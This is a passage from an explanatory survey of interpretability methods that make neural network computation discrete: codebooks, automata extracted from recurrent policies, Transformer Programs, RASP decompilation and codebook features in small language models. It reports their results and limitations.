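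They also showed people word clouds of the words assigned to a code, without the review itself, and asked them to guess whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. The guesses matched the model's prediction 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for word clouds from a clustering method. The study was small, with 14 participants and 19 reviews. The task was also easier than the one in Crafter, because the activations came from the upper layers of a model trained to separate positive from negative reviews. Codes that follow this distinction are less surprising than codes that isolate objects the network was never trained to recognize.

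The decoders in both the text and speech systems also use information besides the codes. The speech decoder was given the speaker's identity, and the text decoder could use the encoder's outputs from before the lookup. The text system's researchers suggest that this extra information may let the codes represent broader categories instead of details. But the codes then describe only part of what the decoder uses.

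## Networks rewritten as state machines and programs

After a codebook has made a network's activations discrete, researchers still have to find out what the network does with the codes. This is easier when everything the network carries forward is discrete. If its memory can take only a few values, a table can list what happens for each combination of value and input, and a person or a computer can check all of it. Researchers have extracted such tables from recurrent neural networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They have also rewritten transformers as computer programs.

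### Finite automata from recurrent networks

The simplest table of this kind describes a finite automaton. An automaton has a fixed list of states, and its table gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. The one below starts in state A and accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.

| State | Verdict | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
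| A: no 0 at the end | accept | B | A |
| B: one 0 at the end | accept | C | A |
| C: two 0s at the end | accept | D | A |
| D: three 0s in a row have occurred | reject | D | D |

Given the string 10001, the automaton moves through states A, B, C, D and D, and rejects. A reader can verify from the four rows that the automaton is correct for strings of any length, which testing individual strings could not establish.

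A recurrent network trained on this task has no explicit list of states, but its hidden states may form clusters that act as states. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) trace the comparison between recurrent networks and automata back to 1989. State clustering, a method from the early 1990s, runs the network on many strings, groups similar hidden states and treats each group as one state of an automaton. The network's moves between groups become the automaton's transitions. This worked well on networks trained on small artificial languages. A 1996 proof also gives a theoretical reason to expect it to work, showing that if a network robustly learns a language that some finite automaton can recognize, its hidden states must be organized to match the automaton.

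In practice, two hidden states in the same cluster may lead to different clusters after the same symbol, so the analyst has to split the cluster or drop the rarer transition. Ginn and colleagues do both in a modern version of the method, which they applied to networks that inflect words, for example turning "run" into "runs". Their machine for Tajik got 93.8 percent of the test words right, the same as a machine that linguistics students had written by hand. For Tagalog, their machine got 38.3 percent right and the handwritten one got 77.8 percent. To get accurate machines, they designed the training to produce well-separated hidden states, so their results are weak evidence of how often ordinary networks have them.

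### Quantized bottlenecks in game-playing networks

An automaton built from clusters is separate from the network and may disagree with it. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, put the discretization inside the network instead. They studied policies, which are networks that choose actions, for instance in a video game. At each step, a recurrent policy computes features from its observation, uses them to update its hidden state, and chooses an action.

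They start with an ordinary trained policy, run it, and record its features and hidden states. They then train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states. The middle layer of each consists of units that can output only −1, 0 or 1. This is a fixed grid like the one in finite scalar quantization. Before rounding, each unit applies the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

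which is flat around x = 0. An ordinary tanh is steepest there, so its units would rarely settle on the middle value. The straight-through estimator handles the rounding during training.

Next, Koul and colleagues insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that features and hidden states pass through the three-valued units. If this makes the policy play worse, they fine-tune it to match the original's action probabilities. They could not train good networks of this kind from scratch on Atari games, so they begin with an ordinary one.

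The table comes from running the modified policy and numbering every distinct combination of unit values that occurs. It has a row for each hidden state and a column for each observation, and each entry is the next state. Because every state also has an action, the result is a Moore machine, an automaton with an output for each state.

The last step, minimization, merges states that give the same results on every possible input. Suppose the extraction had found two copies of state A in the table above. Both would accept, lead to B after a 0, and lead to one of the copies after a 1, so merging them would not change which strings the machine accepts. For this language, the extracted machines had 17 or 18 states, and minimization reduced them to the four in the table.

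The language comes from the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven. For five of them, minimization reduced every extracted machine to the smallest correct one. For strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, a bottleneck of 16 units gave 316 states, which minimization reduced to the correct 4. A bottleneck of 8 units gave 192 states, which minimization reduced to 115, with an accuracy of 96 percent. The remaining language requires the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s to be a multiple of three. Three states are enough, but the minimized machines had 11 and 12 states and made a few mistakes, as did the original network. Minimization merges only states that behave identically, so a slightly wrong machine can stay much larger than necessary.

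Koul and colleagues also designed three synthetic tasks in which an agent must identify which of four modes is active at every step. In the first, the current observation reveals the mode. In the second, the observations are useless and the agent has to memorize a fixed sequence. The third and hardest requires both observation and memory. The smallest correct machines for these tasks have 4, 10 and 10 states, respectively, and the method found them in 11 of 12 runs. In the remaining run, on the hardest task, it produced a machine with 50 states that was 98 percent accurate.

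Nobody knew in advance what machines to expect for Atari games. The table gives the range over four bottleneck sizes for each game.

| Game | Original score | States before minimization | States after | Observation symbols after | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 |
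| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 |

Some of the machines show properties of the policy that are hard to see by watching the game. The Pong machine has three states, one per action, and the next state depends only on the current observation, so the policy uses no memory. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so the policy ignores the screen. It plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. The Freeway policy moves up at every step.

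In Breakout, converting the network to a state machine roughly halved the score. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders reconstructed this rare moment badly, so the state machine never pressed the button and ran out of time. A small average reconstruction error evidently doesn't guarantee that rare but critical moments are reconstructed well.

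The small machines may also fail to capture what the network would do in situations that never came up during play. The transition table contains only the combinations of state and observation that occurred. One of the Breakout machines had 1,898 states and 1,874 observation symbols before minimization, which makes over 3.5 million possible combinations. Because the two counts are so close, many states probably occurred with only one observation, as one would expect in a deterministic game that unfolds the same way each time. Most of the table would then be empty, and the minimization technique, from 1959, can fill the gaps in whatever way allows the most merging. The resulting eight states reproduce the recorded play, but the filled-in transitions may not match what the network would do.

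Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, raise a different objection, that minimization can merge states that differ in meaning. Two states might both move the paddle up, one because the ball is approaching and the other because the paddle is returning to the center. The researchers therefore start their analysis from the unminimized machine, which again has hundreds or thousands of states. Its observation symbols are only numbers, so a rule such as "after observation 7, move up" explains little until someone works out which screens count as observation 7, and Koul and colleagues left that to future work.

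A large state machine can still be useful, because software can check it against formal rules about what must always or never happen without anyone having to understand the individual states. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same kind of autoencoder to extract finite controllers that can be checked this way.

### Transformer Programs

A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates step by step, since each position can draw on many others. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) therefore converts transformers into Python code. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

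A Transformer Program can be converted into code only because the network is restricted from the start. Each layer writes its output to a new slot in the residual stream, as a named variable, instead of adding it to a shared sum. Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of a fixed number of values, such as a token or a position.

An attention head reads a query variable, a key variable and a value variable. A learned rule pairs each possible query with exactly one key. At each position, the head copies the value from the nearest other position with a matching key, or from the first position if there is no match. Other heads count the matches instead. Each MLP layer becomes a lookup table with two input variables, so it has 64 entries if each variable has 8 possible values. Only the final classifier, which adds up a score for each possible answer, keeps real-valued weights.

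A choice such as which variable to read has no useful gradient, so during training the network keeps a probability for each option and works with random samples. These samples blend several options at first, but become almost entirely one option as a "temperature" setting falls from 3 to 0.01 during training. Afterwards the researchers take the most probable option for every choice and print the result as code.

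Their simplest program solves a small recall task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the program must output the number that followed that letter earlier in the input. For the input b3c1a3c, the answer is 1. The network has two layers with one attention head each.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | b | 3 | c | 1 | a | 3 | c |
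| Copied by the first head | start | start | b | 3 | c | 1 | a | 3 |

The first head uses positions as query and key, and copies the previous token to each position. The second head compares the current token with these copies. At position 7 the token is c, so the second head attends to position 4, where the first head copied c, and copies the token there, which is 1. If the letter is new, nothing matches, so the head attends to the start marker and the program outputs "unknown". The program made no mistakes on the test set.

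Even this short program has a rule that is hard to interpret. At position 9, the first head copies from position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head only needs information about what came before the numbers, but nothing in the code shows this, so the reader has to work it out.

The best programs got more than 99 percent of tokens right on five of seven harder tasks with short inputs, such as sorting, reversing a string and checking brackets. On the other two, they reached 98.4 percent on a "double histogram" task, which asks how many different tokens occur equally often, and 75.7 percent on ranking tokens by frequency. Most of these inputs had at most eight tokens. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the length and the vocabulary to 16, accuracy fell, and in the hardest case the programs scored more than 50 percentage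 points lower than ordinary transformers.

Training seems to be a bigger obstacle than the restrictions. A simple program with two layers reverses strings of any length, but three training runs with inputs of up to 16 tokens got only about 24 percent of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choice of inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9 percent and the third 80.8 percent.

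On real text, the programs look competitive at first sight.

| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Question type (accuracy) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Movie-review sentiment (accuracy) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective (accuracy) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic (accuracy) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

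The baselines use individual words and ignore their order. On the last three tasks they come within about two points of both networks, so these tasks hardly test what a transformer adds. The ordinary transformers were small and trained only on the task data, apart from ready-made word vectors, so the comparison doesn't extend to models with large-scale pretraining.

### Programs that are discrete and still opaque

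The learned programs are much longer than a person would write. The best program for each of the seven tasks had between 324 and 9,975 lines before simplification and between 160 and 892 afterwards. The programs also solve the tasks in unfamiliar ways. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling most of the later ones, and finding one makes the corresponding answer more likely. The program combines dozens of these signals to sort the list. Friedman and colleagues concede that programs for complex tasks are better understood as collections of readable parts than as a single readable algorithm.

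In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examine how much one can understand a learned program by reading its parts. They begin by counting an answer as correct only if every token in it is correct. The table shows their best runs before and after they changed the training, mainly by adding or rebalancing examples. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers correct after the changes |
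|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Double histogram | 98.4 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9 | 16.5 | 57.6 |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5 | 39.7 | 84.2 |
| Addition | 75.1 | 2.7 | 76.3 |

The last figure for frequency ranking comes from the network before discretization and a test with more ties. The additions involve numbers of at most two digits.

The histogram program is the strongest evidence for the approach. It labels each value with the number of times it occurs, and it got every test input right. But a formal verifier found that the program answers six when given seven copies of 4. The code shows that it counts to seven correctly, but its final classifier has no label for seven because no training example had that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. They then tested each network on all 335,922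 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols and found no errors.

Frequency ranking went less well. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program gives 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to one count. The program correctly finds four 4s, and the classifier then uses this number to adjust the scores for second place. The score for answer 3 falls from 15.9 to 7.3, while the score for answer 4 falls only from 15.8 to 14.4. This explains only one error on one input. Every line of the program is exact and anyone can run it in a debugger, but it has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and they did not recover its overall method for ranking.

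The time needed for full checks also grows quickly with input length. For double histogram, the verifier needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours. Lee and colleagues could still run the program on every input of length eight, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with length.

They also measured how much accuracy is lost when the choices become discrete. At one point in training, an addition network that still blended its options got 90.5 percent of answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2 percent. Continuing to lower the temperature helped only partly, and that run ended at 56.1 percent. On double histogram, five networks exceeded 99.8 percent while they still blended their options. Only one kept a perfect score to the end, and the worst fell to 32 percent.

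### Shorter programs

One way to get readable programs is to restrict the network further. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, let every variable be a single number. Attention heads only fetch a number from another position, and each small MLP combines two numbers. Symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits given data, then replaces each MLP with an expression. For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the simplified program is

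y = a + b − 2ab,

where a and b are the two bits. This is exactly right: the formula gives 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They were 98 percent accurate on balanced parentheses, 67 percent on a division task, and 2 percent on a simulation of magnetic motion. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search cannot express, and they describe their models as relatively small. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. The wiring, meaning which variable goes where, is discrete, but the variables can take any real value.

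*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites small transformers, trained in the usual way, as programs. The initial program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. The method then removes or simplifies parts of the program as long as it still gives the network's answer on at least 90 percent of inputs. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. The final program computes the share of each character and outputs the one with the largest share.

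This worked for networks that had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Among the networks that handled the longer inputs, they could decompile all eight trained on algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 trained on formal languages. They recovered no short program from any network that failed on longer inputs, perhaps because those networks rely on too many special cases for a short program to exist. Finding a short program thus seems to depend more on what the network has learned than on making its variables discrete, since the recovered programs contain averages and other continuous quantities. The 90 percent threshold also allows a program to differ from the network on one input in ten.

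Larger transformers can contain similar structure. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports neurons that correspond to an automaton's transition rules in GPT-2 models with up to 744 million parameters, trained to track a changing state. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might.

### Language models with discrete layers

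Some newer language models include a codebook in their design. *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) proposes a text classifier that assigns a discrete symbol in every layer, and the sequence of symbols serves as an explanation. For a headline about a basketball championship, the sequence was "227 → 227" and the classifier chose "sports". The experiments cover only one collection of news articles. Training rewards symbols for matching the classes, so symbol 227 may be little more than another name for "sports". The classifier also adds the symbol's vector to the original activation instead of replacing it, so information can bypass the symbol.

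At the largest scale, researchers use codebooks to improve performance. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) introduced a model that predicts both the next token and upcoming "concepts" that each cover several tokens. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) scaled this approach to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. The model averages the activations of neighboring tokens, splits the average into segments, and learns a separate codebook for each segment. S segments with N codes each give N^S combinations.

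This model matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the model it extends, after 51.3 percent of the training text and finished 2.45 points ahead on average across benchmarks, but it is also larger. Compared with a baseline of the same size, it reached nearly the same training loss with 85 percent of the computation.

When the model predicts a concept, it assigns a probability to every code and passes on the weighted average, whereas a Moore machine computes through discrete codes. If the codes (2, 2) and (6, 2) each get a probability of one half, the next layers receive (4, 2), which is not in the codebook. The layers that predict tokens also receive the ordinary activations directly. Retraining only the 17-million-parameter quantization module can adapt the model to a new subject area, so the codes do influence what it writes. But a reader still could not determine from a list of the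 codes which information the later layers received.

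## A language model retrained to compute through discrete codes

In October 2023 Tamkin and colleagues introduced codebook features, a method that replaces the outputs of a language model's layers with sums of codes and retrains the model to work with them. They applied it to models with up to 410 million parameters, which was small even then, and presented it at the ICML conference in 2024. Their experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to compute through codes, and raise the question of whether the codes explain the original model or only the retrained one.

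### How codebook features work

A codebook can go on an attention head, an MLP layer, or both. It replaces the output of that component with codes, which the network then adds to the residual stream. The stream itself has no codebook. If every head and MLP layer has one, the stream holds only the current token's vector plus the codes added to it. If only the heads have codebooks, the MLP layers still add ordinary continuous vectors to the stream, so information can bypass the codes.

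Each codebook outputs the sum of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation. For the activation (3, 1) and the codes (2, 2), (6, 2) and (−1, 0) from the first section, a codebook with k = 2 selects (6, 2) and (2, 2), so the later layers receive (8, 4). That vector points in roughly the same direction as the activation but is almost three times as long, and its squared error is 34.

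The training loss keeps such errors in check. It is

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(â, sg(a)),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, a is the activation, â is the sum of the chosen codes, MSE is their mean squared difference and λ is 1. In the example, the sum is off by (5, 3), so training moves both codes in the direction (−5, −3). A step of one tenth of the error changes them to (5.5, 1.7) and (1.5, 1.7), which lowers the squared error from 34 to about 22. Both codes move by the same amount because the error belongs to their sum.

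Because of the stop-gradient sg, this term updates only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues left out the commitment loss used in a VQ-VAE because they found that pulling the activations toward the codes damaged the network's abilities. The network's own weights are therefore trained only to improve its predictions, and the straight-through estimator carries gradients past the choice of codes.

Codebooks have 10,000 codes by default. Training starts from a language model that has already been trained. For MLP layers, the researchers also tried grouped codebooks, which split an activation into 16 equal pieces, give each piece its own smaller codebook and join the results.

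### TokFSM, a task with known states

The researchers built an artificial dataset, TokFSM, to compare codes with a known answer. It comes from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each with ten randomly chosen and equally likely successors. The model receives single digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 arrive as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It has to combine pairs of digits into states and then write a permitted successor one digit at a time. The model has four layers with 128 coordinates each.

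Next-digit accuracy is low even without codebooks because the next state is random. The first digit of a successor is mostly guesswork, but the second is easier to predict. The machine allows 686 combinations of a state and the first digit of its successor, or about 6.9 per state, so the best guess for the second digit is right about 69 percent of the time. The share of valid transitions in sequences the model generates is more informative than next-digit accuracy. Choosing states at random would make 10 percent of transitions valid.

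| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Next digit correct | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLP layers | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLP layers | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLP layers | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and MLP layers | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

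Codebooks on the attention heads alone barely affect performance. With a single active code (k = 1) at every head and every MLP layer, the model loses a third of its valid transitions, though next-digit accuracy falls by only about one point. Recovering those transitions takes 128 active codes per codebook, which is also the number of coordinates in an MLP layer's output. Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the version with k = 1 everywhere, which is the easiest to interpret but follows the machine's rules least reliably.

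In that model, the first MLP layer has codes that respond to single digits. This is probably all that layer can detect, because the model runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so the first MLP layer works only from the current token. The three later MLP layers have "state codes", which are active on the second digit of one particular state, and "state-plus-digit codes", which are active on a particular digit after a particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third MLP layer is a state code that is active on the 0 of state 40.

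Most codes were never active on the test sequences. Of the 10,000 codes in each MLP codebook, the first layer used 11, the second 1,027, the third 943 and the fourth 247. The first layer's count is consistent with a layer that tells ten digits apart. The counts for the second and third layers are of the same order of magnitude as the 786 states and state-digit combinations. Models that started with fewer codes did worse, so the extra codes seem to help during training even if most end up unused.

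The researchers then tested each state code as a detector for its state. Precision is the share of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it catches. They compared each code with the neuron that had the highest precision when its threshold was set to match the code's recall. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5 percent. This is good evidence that codes separate states that neurons mix together. But single neurons are a weak baseline, because superposition predicts that concepts lie along directions that combine many neurons. Comparing each code with the best direction for its state would have been a stricter test.

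### Swapping one state for another

A code can detect a state without affecting the output. To test for an effect, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with those of a different state and let the model continue from there. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, to compare the resulting predictions with those for the new state over 500 random transitions.

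Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes worked even better, making the two sets of predictions nearly identical. Changing the codes in just one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The model evidently stores the state in several MLP layers, so someone who tested a single code and saw little change could wrongly conclude that the code didn't matter.

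With k = 1, though, a code is the entire output of its layer, so replacing it replaces everything the layer contributes. That should change the predictions in an ordinary network too. The new finding is that one fixed vector per state is enough, whatever came earlier in the sequence. The experiment is weaker evidence about models with many active codes, where each code is only one part of a sum.

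The correspondence between codes and states was also clearer in the earlier layers, where nearly all state codes were "pure", meaning active for only one state. In later layers, more codes covered several states, and the network's predictions for the next digit were much more similar for states that shared a code than for randomly chosen states. The researchers suspect that the network shifts from identifying the current state to preparing its prediction, so it no longer needs to separate states that lead to similar predictions. A late code may therefore clearly indicate what comes next but look like an odd mixture to a reader who examines only the text that activates it.

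Other codes were harder to explain. Some attention codes responded to all states that begin with the same digit, even though those states have nothing else in common. These codes may be an intermediate step or a useless leftover. Some codes followed no pattern that the researchers could find, even though they had written the dataset's rules themselves.

### What codes cost a language model

The researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two language models, which has 24 layers and 410 million parameters, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the number of codes active in each layer for one token. This number is k times 16 for both the attention models, which have 16 heads per layer, and the grouped MLP codebooks.

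| Model | Active codes per layer | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention, k = 8 | 128 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, attention, k = 64 | 1,024 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP, k = 100 | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410M, MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 | 1,024 | 2.57 | 48.46% |

With k = 8 on the attention heads, the model loses 3.8 percentage points and matches an ordinary model with about 40 percent as many parameters. That is a moderate drop for a model with a bottleneck in all 24 layers. However, its MLP layers are unrestricted, and none of the 24-layer models in the comparison has codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP layers. Results on TokFSM suggest that using both would lower performance further.

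In a summary for the research group FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues add that accuracy usually falls by less than 5 percent even when the bottleneck cuts an activation's information content more than 100-fold. That figure apparently comes from comparing one eight-code codebook with a whole 1,024-coordinate activation, but each attention layer has sixteen such codebooks.

MLP codebooks do worse than attention codebooks until they are grouped, which raises accuracy by six points. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the grouping. The grouped version has ten times as many active codes, equal to the number of coordinates in the activation. The researchers also trained its codes at ten times the default learning rate, which they report added 4 to 5 points. The ungrouped version might also have improved at the higher rate, but it was not trained that way.

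On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a one-layer model with attention codebooks predicted 57.9 percent of tokens correctly. It beat the original model's 56.2 percent only because it had additional training on the stories. The same training without codebooks gave 59.3 percent. A version with MLP codebooks and k = 100 reached 59.5 percent, so the MLP codebooks did not measurably reduce accuracy in this small model.

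Codebooks also slow a model down, because it has to compare every activation with thousands of codes. Text generation was 69 percent slower in the 410-million-parameter model and about 51 percent slower in one with 70 million parameters. A fast search library reduced the slowdowns to about 51 and 35 percent, respectively.

### What the codes respond to

Some codes in the language models have meanings that are easy to state. In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found one for months after a preposition, one for names starting with B, one for years in the 2000s and one for units of area. In the TinyStories model, they found codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. A code is sometimes active on a token near the relevant word instead of on the word itself. For example, the fighting code can be active on "the" next to "quarrel" but not on "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores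 information at nearby positions and retrieves it through attention.

For a more systematic check, they collected codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a regular expression, a text-search pattern, for each. For example, the pattern for years beginning with 2 matches a 2 followed by three digits. They then compared codes with neurons as they had for TokFSM, using the patterns as the correct answers. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30 percent higher than the neurons'.

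The choice of patterns favors the codes, as the researchers acknowledge. They wrote patterns for codes they had already judged readable, but none for neurons that looked readable. They point out that they searched every neuron in the network for the best match, which helps the neurons, but this search misses neurons that detect something else well. The experiment shows that some codes detect certain things much better than any neuron does. Testing whether codes are more readable in general would require choosing the concepts first or scoring a random sample of codes.

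Many codes would probably do badly in such a test. Most codes in the one-layer models had an understandable meaning, but many in the larger models did not. The Stanford AI Lab's account says that many codes in the 24-layer model "appear uninterpretable at a glance" and leaves open whether more effort or better training would help. Neither publication gives the share of readable codes. The attention version of the 24-layer model has 384 codebooks with 10,000 codes each, or 3.84 million codes, so a few good examples are weak evidence about the rest.

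### Steering topics

Tamkin and colleagues also tried to change what the language models write about. To find topic codes, they looked for codes active on more than half of the tokens in some passage, and kept those that were often active in other passages on the same topic. They then activated these codes at every token while the model wrote. In the weaker version of the intervention, the topic code replaces the least similar of the eight active codes. In the stronger version, eight copies of the topic code replace all eight active codes.

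| Topic (Wikipedia model) | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The percentages give the share of texts that mention the topic. The unsteered model continued the opening "The war was fought" with text about the First World War. With the video-game codes active, the model described a game with one-on-one battles that critics praised. In the TinyStories model, replacing one code also raised mentions of fire from 2.5 to 100 percent and of dragons from 2.5 to 65 percent. The conference version by Tamkin and colleagues also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

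All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so each probably comes from 40 texts, which is enough to establish effects of this size. But the counting method is crude. A text counts as being about video games if it contains the word "game", and about football if it contains a word such as "goal", "player" or "league", so a report on a football game would count for both. The researchers did not score the quality of the steered texts, and they describe the TinyStories ones as often incoherent.

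The two versions also show that users still have to choose a strength with discrete codes, though the choice is simpler than with a continuous steering vector. Eight copies of a code add up to a vector eight times as long as one copy, and using eight instead of one raised the football result from 47.5 to 95 percent.

### Which model do the codes explain?

The codes describe the retrained network, which may differ from the original. The first section's comparison of a retrained and a frozen network is one of several tests in which Tamkin and colleagues left out parts of their training procedure. All the models in the table have codebooks only on their attention heads. The TokFSM figures measure valid transitions, and the others measure correct next tokens.

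| Training | TokFSM | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, everything retrained | 96.39% | 57.91% | 46.16% |
| Random network, everything trained | 52.35% | 55.67% | 38.53% |
| Frozen network, codes trained to predict text | 58.48% | 47.08% | 31.22% |
| Frozen network, codes trained to reconstruct | 43.44% | 51.73% | 28.35% |

The first WikiText figure is slightly lower than the 46.68 percent the researchers report elsewhere for the same kind of model. When the WikiText network is frozen, it reaches only 31 percent accuracy even with codes trained directly for prediction, 19 points below the model without codebooks. Letting the network's weights change recovers 15 of those points, so about a third of the codebook model's accuracy depends on changes to the network. The researchers did not tune each variant thoroughly, so the frozen versions could probably do somewhat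 better, but the gap is large.

Tamkin and colleagues take their results to mean that computation in transformers is sparse along understandable features, or that training can make it so. The results from the frozen networks mainly support the second claim. If the original WikiText model had already computed with something close to eight codes per head, codes fitted to its activations should have preserved more of its accuracy.

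Whether the retrained model computes in the same way as the original matters little to someone willing to use it as a replacement and accept lower accuracy and speed, because the codes are part of the model in use. Using the codes to understand the original model requires evidence that the two compute in the same way. Some overlap is likely because they share starting weights, but similar predictions are not enough to establish this.

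An experiment in *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers built language models whose last layer describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned "prototypes" plus a remainder. Training keeps each prototype close to real activations, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. Models trained this way from the start scored 0.987, while the best score from attaching prototypes to a finished model was 0.473. The prediction loss was practically the same, 1.249 compared with 1.251, so two models can evidently predict equally well even if the activations of one are much more neatly organized.

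One possible remedy is to train the readable model together with a link to the original. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this with models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They trained such a model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of the original, an ordinary model, before every attention and MLP layer. They also trained hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, to make the same predictions as the original.

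Gao and colleagues then changed the part of the sparse model that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with the other mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both tests used four-layer models, and they call the results preliminary. Nobody appears to have built such bridges for codebook features, and without them a code found in the retrained model is at most a hypothesis about the original model.

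One of the sparse models also uses a single coordinate to record how deeply a list is nested, with larger values for deeper nesting. On-or-off codes can express this kind of graded quantity only indirectly.

### Reuse and larger relatives

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have applied codebook features to a language model larger than the original, which had 410 million parameters. The closest follow-up, *CodeUnlearn* (Wu, Dossou and Liu, 2024), uses a smaller model. Wu, Dossou and Liu trained T5-small to translate from English to French and gave it a single codebook of 25,000 codes, eight of which are active at a time. They placed the codebook after the point where the attention output joins the residual stream, so that information could not bypass the codes at that layer.

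The researchers wanted to make the model forget a topic by deleting codes. To find the codes for "love", they compared sentences containing the word with copies that used another word instead, and deleted the codes that were significantly more frequent in the originals. They measured the damage to the translations on a scale where 0 is the model before deletion and 100 is the model without training on the task. Deleting 207 codes caused damage of 113 on sentences about love and 38 on unrelated sentences. For "captain" the figures were 72 and 10, and for the name "Julien" they were 113 and 66.

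Deleting codes hurts the chosen topic most, but the side effects can be considerable. The model also replaces the deleted concept with something else. After losing 133 codes for "Julien", it translated the name as "M. Rochester". Performance on sentences with "like" fell along with performance on "love". Wu and colleagues count this as a success because the two words are related, but it could equally mean that the deleted codes were not specific.

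*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) criticizes codebook features for altering the architecture, slowing the model down and relying mainly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. The last criticism is fair for the language models, whose codes have no overall score, but less so for TokFSM. The paper's alternative keeps only the k most relevant neurons and attention units active during training and removes this restriction afterwards, so the finished model has the standard architecture and speed. The paper tests this method only on a TinyStories model with about 3 million parameters.

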